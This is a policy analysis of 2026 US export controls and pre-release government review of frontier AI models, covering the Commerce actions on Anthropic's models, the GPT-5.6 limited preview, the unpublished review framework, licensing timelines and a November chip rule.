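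Location blocking is much quicker, since developers already use it to keep their services out of certain countries. It would have met most of the letter's restrictions based on location, but foreign persons inside the United States would have kept their access. It also wouldn't stop the people Commerce was most worried about, because an intelligence officer can use a VPN as easily as the ordinary users in China who already do.

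A developer could instead require each business customer to promise by contract that only eligible staff will use the model. This takes the developer little effort and leaves the checking to the customer, which already has to confirm its employees' right to work. According to Reddie, many developers favour something similar and have argued that compliance should focus on users and downstream access. But the promise is only as reliable as the customer's own controls. The June licence requirement also applied to Anthropic, so Anthropic could have been held responsible for an unlicensed export if a customer had broken its promise.

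The customer and Anthropic would then each have to separate access among their own staff. Export lawyers call the arrangements for doing this a technology control plan. When BIS requires one with a licence application, it looks for six elements, according to its FAQs: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A defence contractor may already have most of these in place, but a software start-up probably does not and could not set them up within a few hours.

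Separate access also splits teams. A foreign engineer who cannot open the model may be unable to fix a fault in it or test its safeguards. The separation can fail when an American colleague shares a screen or leaves a session open. HSF Kramer points to the same difficulty for multinational companies, whose American offices may have a tool that they are not allowed to share with foreign colleagues, whether those colleagues work in the United States or abroad.

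Together, these measures could probably have supported a limited service for large American organisations within a few weeks. The service would have relied mainly on contracts and staff lists to control access, with location blocking as a secondary check. The measures would not have kept a public product like Fable 5 available without identity checks on a scale that few online services attempt.

### Foreign employees under the letter of 26 June

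Lutnick's second letter removed much of this burden for Mythos 5 by exempting foreign employees of Anthropic and of the organisations on an approved list. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list included major companies and government agencies.

In effect, Commerce made access depend on a user's employer instead of their nationality. The exemption, as quoted by Axios and Reddie, does not distinguish between countries, so a Chinese engineer at a listed bank could use Mythos 5 on the same terms as a Canadian one, but a Canadian at an unlisted bank could not use it. This was far easier to administer, because Anthropic had to confirm only that a customer was on the list, and the customer decided which of its staff could log in. Lutnick said Commerce made the change because it had evaluated the risks of diversion and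 appropriate safeguards were now in place.

The exemption covered a listed company's "employees", which left the status of contractors and staff at foreign subsidiaries unclear. Large organisations rely on contractors, who work in the same offices and on the same systems but for another company. On a strict reading, a foreign contractor at a listed company was not covered unless the contractor's own firm was also listed. The exemption applied to exports as well as deemed exports, which suggests that a listed company's employees could use the model while abroad, but a subsidiary in Dublin, for example, is a separate company with its own employees.

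The exemption did not cover Fable 5. If Anthropic followed the letter strictly, it had to deny its foreign safety researchers access to the model whose safeguards it was trying to repair.

Foreign partners also had to wait. Anthropic had announced an expansion of Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, but the institutions on the June list were American. Even those institutions could lose their access, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A company on the list that assigned its foreign engineers to work on Mythos 5 might have had to take them off it the next day.

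## The voluntary pre-release review and the export powers behind it

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most powerful models before release. Developers can decline without breaking any rule, but the Commerce Secretary, one of the officials involved, can impose an export licence requirement on a developer at a few hours' notice. Critics on the left and the right say this makes the invitation hard to refuse.

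### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, the parent body of CAISI). The order does not mention export controls or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

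The departments had to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the term further. Because the test concerns only cyber abilities, a model that was dangerously good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking would seem to fall outside the order.

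The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Press reports often describe this as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit the time between the release to partners and a public launch, so a developer could follow it exactly and still launch publicly well over 30 days after giving the model to the government.

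A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR also notes that the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted.

The clause that the administration cites most often, in section 3(c), provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. This prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system, but it does not forbid them from requiring licences under another law. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) omits the words "in this section", which makes the clause look broader than it is.

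Section 5 removes most of the remaining doubt by preserving each department's existing legal authority, including Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). It also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so Anthropic could not have relied on the disclaimer in court when Commerce restricted its models ten days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but the order's text left Commerce free to act.

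### What CAISI does

CAISI was testing models before the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected that reviews under the order might build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

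The order does not name CAISI, however, and gives the NSA the decision about the threshold. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public learns about the reviews. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it says officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order.

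CAISI still did the testing in the GPT-5.6 review, the only one that outsiders know much about. Kessler, the head of BIS, also told Congress in July that assessing models was CAISI's job. It is less clear who acts on the results. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that no single department or official had full responsibility in early August. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together.

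Lutnick's position matters most for export licences, because his department, Commerce, contains both CAISI and BIS. If CAISI's testers find a model dangerous, they can get their results to the person who signed the June letters to Anthropic without going outside the department.

### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a review before the framework existed. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models on 12 June, and the White House had been able to preview what the model could do, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

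On Wednesday 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. By the next day, news had emerged that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small set of partners. Axios' source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

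OpenAI started the limited preview on Friday 26 June, the same day that Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios called the partners government-approved, and 高 reports that officials had to approve access case by case. These accounts differ on whether OpenAI needed officials' consent or only told them who the partners were. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners", among others.

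The restrictions ended in the second week of July. On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch after more testing by CAISI and meetings with officials (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI announced the launch date late that night and made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not list the changes in that account, so it is hard to know whether the review made the model safer.

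The limited preview lasted 13 days. If the review began when OpenAI started working with officials on the release, it took more than 27 days. Tech Policy Press argues that the case exposed gaps in the order, which does not specify when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. The outlet suggests that a developer should be free to release the model by default once the time expires.

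Foreign customers had to wait for GPT-5.6 even though no licence requirement is known to have applied to it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that the preview went at first to a small set of US companies. OpenAI did not say it was expanding preview access globally until it announced the launch date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. So an informal request delayed the model's release abroad by more than a week, without BIS having to decide whether using the model would be an export.

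### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the departments had met their 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The White House has not published the framework, so what outsiders know of it comes from people who attended or were briefed on those meetings. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, which gives these details:

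- **Coverage.** A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of those terms.
- **Security.** During the government's 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- **Reviewers.** Officials from several parts of the administration take part.
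- **Timing.** Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to public release instead of early versions.

The timing helps officials test a version close to the one the public will use, including its safeguards. But by then the developer has usually finished its preparations and may have customers waiting, so each extra day of review costs it more. A problem found at that stage is more likely to delay the launch than one found months earlier.

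The reported definition of a covered model is hard to reconcile with the order. The definition refers to "national security risks", which could include biological weapons or other dangers, while the order has the NSA set a threshold using a classified test of cyber abilities. Officials may apply the two together, so that developers use the general description to decide when to ask whether a model is covered, and officials use the classified threshold to decide whether it is. If so, a developer might not know whether its model is covered until officials have tested it.

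#### Open-weight models

The review does not cover open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Axios reports that the framework says it should not be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Similarly, published weights are generally outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

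There are practical reasons for the exemption. Open models were less capable than the best closed ones at the time, and many come from Chinese developers who are unlikely to submit them to the NSA. American companies that favour open models, including Nvidia and Meta, also opposed early restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Lutnick in the week before the meeting, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but the report doesn't show that his talks with them affected the framework.

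But the exemption excludes from review the releases for which an early review would be most useful. Since nobody can recall published weights, officials can prevent harm only before publication. An American developer that trained an open model as capable as Mythos 5 could apparently publish it without any review. BIS could still send the developer a letter before publication, while the weights remain subject to the EAR, but it would have to learn about the model some other way.

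The exemption may not last. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, and 高 says the exemption applies for now.

#### Secrecy

Trump's order requires secrecy for the benchmarking process but not for the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. The Daily Signal reported that others have defended the secrecy on national security grounds, or because the framework will change as the technology develops.

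The case for keeping the test itself secret is fairly strong, since publishing the hacking tasks would help developers train for the test and might help attackers too, but it does not justify keeping basic procedure secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, objected in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it.

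Secrecy could also reduce participation. According to Semafor, companies that officials have not briefed may decline to submit models because they know too little about the process. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that secrecy harms competition, because only big companies have read the rules. A smaller laboratory close to the frontier has to guess whether its next model is covered and how much time to allow for review.

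Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. Under the order, trusted partners should promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and they are not limited to Americans. Eligibility matters to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 midway through an evaluation in June.

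### What has become public since August

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since. No amendment is public either, but officials could change the framework without telling anyone outside the companies involved.

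In September, sources who follow the process closely told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they still did not know how a company should approach the government, who reviews the models or how to define a covered model. According to one description in the article, the government assumes that companies know when they are making a new frontier model. A White House official said only that work with industry to implement the framework was continuing.

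Several major models have come out since then, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini 4. There appears to be no public account of how the framework applied to any of them. The government has not said whether the models met the NSA's threshold, how long officials had access, whether they asked for changes or who chose the early users.

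This silence is weak evidence that no reviews took place, because the order provides for nondisclosure requirements, the threshold is secret, and CAISI had instructions to pause its public reports. There is some reason to expect a review in Anthropic's case, because the early access it promised the government in June would cover Mythos 5.2 if that model materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

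No new licence requirement for these models seems to have become public. An is-informed letter can stay secret, but one that cut off all foreign users of a popular model would be very hard to hide. A narrower letter, covering a few customers or the transfer of weights to a particular country, might go unnoticed.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

The White House denies that it approves releases. When Axios reported the green light for GPT-5.6, an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing. That overstates section 3(c), but the official is right that the law requires no such permission. The table compares the review with an ordinary export licence application.

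| | Export licence | Pre-release review |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | ECRA and the EAR | Executive Order 14409 and an unpublished framework |
| Who decides | BIS, with other departments | The NSA's director sets the threshold; several officials take part in the review |
| Time allowed | 90 days, with pauses | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Reasons and appeal | Written reasons for a denial, and a right to appeal | Neither appears in the order |
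| Going ahead without it | A violation, with possible criminal penalties | No penalty in the order |

Critics reply that the export power supplies the penalty that the voluntary review lacks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the June action against Anthropic an "implicit threat" to all future frontier models. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation argued when Trump signed the order that it would lead to involuntary preapproval, and by 26 June considered itself proved right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it a system of "soft compliance". Ji thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model poses a national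 security risk.

Kessler came close to acknowledging this pressure at the House hearing in July, when he said that companies know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread. He did not threaten to use them on a company that skipped the review, and he had no need to, because developers had just seen Commerce use them.

If a developer declines the review and launches a powerful model worldwide that worries officials, Commerce can send a letter the next day requiring a licence for every foreign user. The developer would probably have to turn the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did for almost three weeks with no time to warn customers. OpenAI's limited preview was shorter, and the company could plan for it. A developer that thought a letter at all likely could sensibly choose the preview, even if it believed the letter would be unlawful.

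Just Security is more confident that the law protects companies. It argues that the administration could not have created a mandatory permitting system without authority from Congress, and that courts would immediately block an attempt to do so. That is probably right about an open requirement to get permission before every release. But Commerce could instead send an export letter to a single company. It would then have to defend only that letter, under a statute that limits judicial review, and it could withdraw the letter before a judge ruled, as it did in June.

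For Anthropic, the review is explicitly tied to the export power. If the company refused to cooperate on its next major model, Commerce could call that a breach of the June commitments and bring back the licence requirement, so Anthropic's participation is hard to call voluntary.

The evidence about OpenAI is more mixed. The company was already working with officials before the letter to Anthropic, so fear of a similar letter cannot explain why the talks began. That fear may explain why, two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly disliked. OpenAI said it agreed because this was the strongest path to broader availability, which suggests it thought refusing could delay the release further.

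Companies also have reasons to cooperate other than export controls. OpenAI has a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems, and any company with such a contract has an interest in good relations with the government. Some developers want more oversight. According to 高, Anthropic supports mandatory testing and would let the government block high-risk models. Early testing can also find flaws that the developer missed, and Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

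The phrase "licensing in practice" is partly misleading because a developer that completes the review, unlike a licence holder, gets no legal permission to export anything. Anthropic still received Lutnick's letter three days after launching Fable 5, even though government testers had examined the model beforehand. A developer may therefore accept the delay of a licensing system without gaining much legal protection.

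On the public evidence, the White House is right that no law requires its approval, but its claim that release decisions rest entirely with the companies does not fit what happened with GPT-5.6. Officials asked for the limits, the company said it would have preferred a normal launch, and the broad release followed further government testing. It is less clear whether this has become a system, because GPT-5.6 is a single case that predates the framework. The best test would be a developer refusing a request to delay a release, but none is publicly known to have done so since June.

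## What a licensing decision says about a launch date

Journalists use "approval" for different kinds of decisions, some of which lead to access much sooner than others. In late June 2026, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the administration had approved a limited release of Mythos 5. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* describes a launch that the White House said needed no permission. In November, Reuters used the word in *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), when few of the chips had reached mainland China.

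### Five events that headlines call approval

| Event | What it permits | What must still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The exports in the application, subject to conditions | The exporter meets the conditions and delivers. The buyer's government may also have to allow the import. |
| Exemption for named recipients | Supply to the listed organisations without a licence | The developer sets up their access. Everyone else needs a further decision. |
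| Removal of the licence requirement | Supply to anyone whom no other rule bars | The developer decides to launch and turns access on. |
| Informal go-ahead after review | Nothing that the law did not already allow | The developer launches. |
| An official's promise of approval | Nothing yet | Officials change the rule or issue the licence, and the exporter then delivers. |

No developer has publicly reported receiving an individual licence for a frontier model, so the evidence on how soon access follows a licence comes from licensed chip exports.

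After the exemption for Mythos 5 on 26 June, Anthropic still had to set up access for the listed organisations, and it had done so for some of them by 30 June.

Removing the licence requirement has the widest legal effect, but it doesn't oblige a developer to launch anything. When the Commerce Department removed it for both of Anthropic's models, the company offered Fable 5 to the public the next day but kept Mythos 5 for selected partners.

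An informal go-ahead is harder to classify. OpenAI could probably have launched GPT-5.6 worldwide on 26 June without breaking export law, but the go-ahead mattered because OpenAI had agreed to wait for it. OpenAI launched the model two days after a source confirmed the go-ahead to Axios.

Promises are the easiest of the five to mistake for something more. In July 2025 Nvidia was applying to resume sales of its H20 chip to China and said US officials had assured it of prompt authorisation, according to Wccftech, but it still needed the licences. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, said he would seek an explanation from the Commerce Department.

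### The record for models

The public record contains two cases in which US officials first limited access to a frontier model and then relented.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | Exemption for listed organisations, Mythos 5 only, 26 June | 14 |
| Same order | Removal of the requirement for both models, 30 June | 18 |
| Same order | Fable 5 back online worldwide, 1 July | 19 |
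| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Go-ahead confirmed by a source, 7 July | 11 |
| Same preview | General availability, 9 July | 13 |

The go-ahead for GPT-5.6 took 12 days if one counts to 8 July, the date on Axios' report.

Two cases are far too few to give a typical interval, and these two are not independent. They fell within the same four weeks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in both. Both companies could also put a lot of effort into the talks. Axios reported that OpenAI, for example, sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. A small developer might not be able to do that.

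In Anthropic's case, Lutnick ended the licence requirement by letter and no official had to decide an application, so the 18 days can't be used to estimate how long an application takes. A developer that did have to apply would get a better estimate from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) 2025 average of 62 days, though that figure comes mostly from other kinds of export.

The two cases are most alike in how quickly public access followed once officials relented, within one day for Fable 5 and two for GPT-5.6. Both developers were ready to launch. Fable 5 had already run for three days before the shutdown. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the limited preview had replaced an "open access launch" planned for the same day. Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the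 customers", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. A developer that was still testing its model, or was content to serve only partners, would probably take longer to launch.

Fable 5 returned in stages. Anthropic restored it first on its own website, apps and developer platform, and said that access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. A foreign company that buys the model through one of those services may therefore have had to wait beyond 1 July.

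### Why approved chips took months to arrive

The same process can take more than a month for hardware. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the resulting rule 36 days later, on 13 January.

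Under the January rule, which did not license any sale, BIS agreed to consider applications case by case if the exporter could show that the sale would not reduce the chip production available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer had procedures for complying with export rules, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product.

By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). On 14 July, more than seven months after Trump's announcement, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, although each had US clearance to buy up to 100,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips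 Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

Licence records from December 2025 to May 2026 show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is about a quarter of the chips requested, but it is not an approval rate, because BIS may not have decided the other applications yet. The records label the approved chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

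The American conditions caused part of the delay. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China first had to go to the United States for testing, and the importer paid a 25% tariff there. But by the summer the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not allowed large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

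The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales. If so, an applicant's wait depends partly on how much senior officials care about the case, and the average wait across all applications is a poor guide to how long a politically important one will take.

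A forecaster who had treated Nvidia's export licences for China as a promise of delivery would have been badly wrong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Those sales may include some of the chips held in Hong Kong. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

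China is an extreme case, because a buyer's government rarely objects to the purchase. The Gulf might offer a better comparison. On 10 July 2026 the administration loosened its controls on the United Arab Emirates, making it easier to export Nvidia's AI chips there. The change applied to the whole country, so it is closer to removing a requirement than to granting a licence. It does not show when any chips will arrive, because buyers still have to obtain them, house them and find power to run them.

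A hosted model avoids most of these steps because it already runs on the developer's servers. The developer can give a customer in Oslo access by changing a setting, with no factory, laboratory or customs office involved. It can withdraw access just as quickly, whereas the US government cannot recall a chip from a data centre in Shenzhen. Officials may be more willing to lift restrictions on a model early because they can reverse the decision if they turn out to be wrong.

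The advantage is smaller for a developer that wants to run a copy of the model abroad. It needs a data centre there with enough advanced chips, and the launch may have to wait if the chips have not arrived.

### A worked forecast

If officials clear a new hosted model for a group of trusted partners today, what is the chance that the public can use it within 30 days in most of the countries where the developer normally sells?

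Four things must go right for that to happen. The table gives an estimate for each, assuming the ones above it do. The last column shows how the final answer changes as that estimate moves across its range and the others stay fixed.

| Condition | Estimate | Plausible range | Resulting chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer plans a public release soon | 80% | 5–97% | 3–52% |
| Officials drop their objections within 25 days | 70% | 40–90% | 24–55% |
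| The developer is ready and launches in time | 85% | 70–95% | 35–48% |
| The launch includes foreign customers from the start | 90% | 75–98% | 36–47% |

Multiplying the four estimates gives 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 43%.

These numbers are judgements, but the second has some basis in the record. Officials relented within 25 days in both known cases. They did so four days after the exemption for Mythos 5 and 11 days after the GPT-5.6 preview began. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for very small samples, gives the chance of another success as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n attempts. It assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely before the first attempt. Two successes in two attempts give 75%. The estimate here is a little lower because the two cases had so much in common.

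Another method is to skip the separate steps and count outcomes. GPT-5.6 reached the general public 13 days after partners got it. Mythos 5 did not, because Anthropic meant it for selected partners. With one success in two attempts, the same formula gives 50%. This is close to 43%, but two cases are compatible with almost any estimate between 25% and 75%.

The developer's plan matters most. If the developer has said it will offer the model only to partners, the chance falls to about 3%, even if officials are friendly. If it has announced a public launch, the chance rises to about 52%. A forecaster can often find the plan in the developer's announcement. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, OpenAI said it planned to make the model generally available "in the coming weeks", and it did so within two weeks.

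Once a public launch has been announced, the main uncertainty is whether officials will allow it. Raising the second estimate, the chance that they will, from 40% to 90% raises the chance of release from 30% to 67%. The kind of approval also matters. If Commerce had removed a licence requirement and officials had no other objection, the second condition would already hold, and the chance of release would be about 74%.

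The June shutdown tested this kind of forecast. In mid-June, prediction markets put the chance that Anthropic would restore access in the United States by 1 July at roughly 58–67%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. A forecast of "before July" would have been wrong by a day, so the exact wording of the question can matter as much as the reasoning. One outcome is not enough to judge whether the markets' odds were sensible.

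Tech Jacks Solutions also corrected an earlier report that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with nationality checks. The developer's status page is a safer source on whether a model is available.

### Why silence about licences means little

Most releases of hosted models need no licence, so there is usually none to report. If a model has not launched abroad and nobody has reported a licence for it, that does not show that the developer is stuck in the licensing process.

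Hearing nothing about licences is slight evidence against a licensing delay. Suppose, using rough numbers, that an observer starts with a 10% suspicion that licensing trouble is holding up a launch. If there is no trouble, the chance of hearing nothing is perhaps 98%. If there is trouble, the company and officials might still keep it quiet 60% of the time. After hearing nothing, the observer should lower the suspicion from 10% to about 6%.

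Licensing is fairly secret, so the 60% is not exaggerated out of caution. In July Kessler told Congress that the Commerce Department had given it a list of H200 applications and their status, but the list was confidential. The public saw detailed records only in November, after the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman, Brian Mast, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to release them. The committee calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the statute's history. By then, some of the approvals were nearly a year old. BIS may therefore have already granted a licence even if an observer has heard nothing about it.

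### Other reasons for a later launch abroad

Foreign governments can delay a launch for their own reasons, and a US export licence would not shorten that delay. Beijing held up sales of the H200 chip after Washington had approved them. A regulator can similarly delay a model by asking how it handles personal data or by requiring safety documents before it goes on sale. The developer may then launch at home first and in the regulator's country later.

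Computing capacity can also limit a model's release, because a developer may not have enough chips to open a popular model to the whole world at once. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on it until 7 July, and required separate usage credits after that. The company did not give a reason, but such limits would be a normal way to ration a model that is expensive to run. A developer short of chips could instead open the model to one region at a time.

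A developer's own safety process can delay a release for longer than any government restriction has so far. On 30 November 2026, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had postponed its newest model by six weeks to develop better protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Six weeks is more than twice as long as the export controls on Fable 5 lasted. In the worked forecast, a six-week delay would reduce the chance of release within 30 days to almost zero, whatever officials decided.

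If American customers are waiting too, the developer's own testing is a more likely cause of the delay than an export licence, because a licence requirement normally restricts only foreign customers. If Americans already have the model, foreign regulation, limited capacity and export controls all become more plausible. This comparison can mislead, however, since Americans also lost access to Fable 5 under the June order.

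## Other national security controls that affect the same release

An American developer that needs no export licence for a model may still be unable to run it where it wants, or to sell it to everyone who wants to buy it. For a developer expanding abroad, the most likely obstacle is the rule on advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule restricts hardware, so it can slow a launch even when officials have no concerns about the model.

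### The November 2026 chip rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule and decides licence applications under it, but according to the BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule's text uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's term.

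BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, according to the legal alert *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). But US export controls did not bar the Chinese company from renting the same chips in someone else's data centre, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS now seems less sure that all such arrangements were lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's new assertions about past deployments significant but contestable.

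An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will supply more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

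A cluster of 760 H200s is small by the standards of frontier AI. Running nonstop at full rated speed, it would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS once set for controlling weights. The requirement therefore affects Chinese companies that rent chips to run a model or train a modest one, as well as those trying to train a frontier model.

BIS blocked several ways round the threshold. Data centres that are networked to share work count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between small sites. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. The controls still apply if the chips are inside a foreign-made server. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain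 a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

Under the rule, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence, subject to monthly reporting. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

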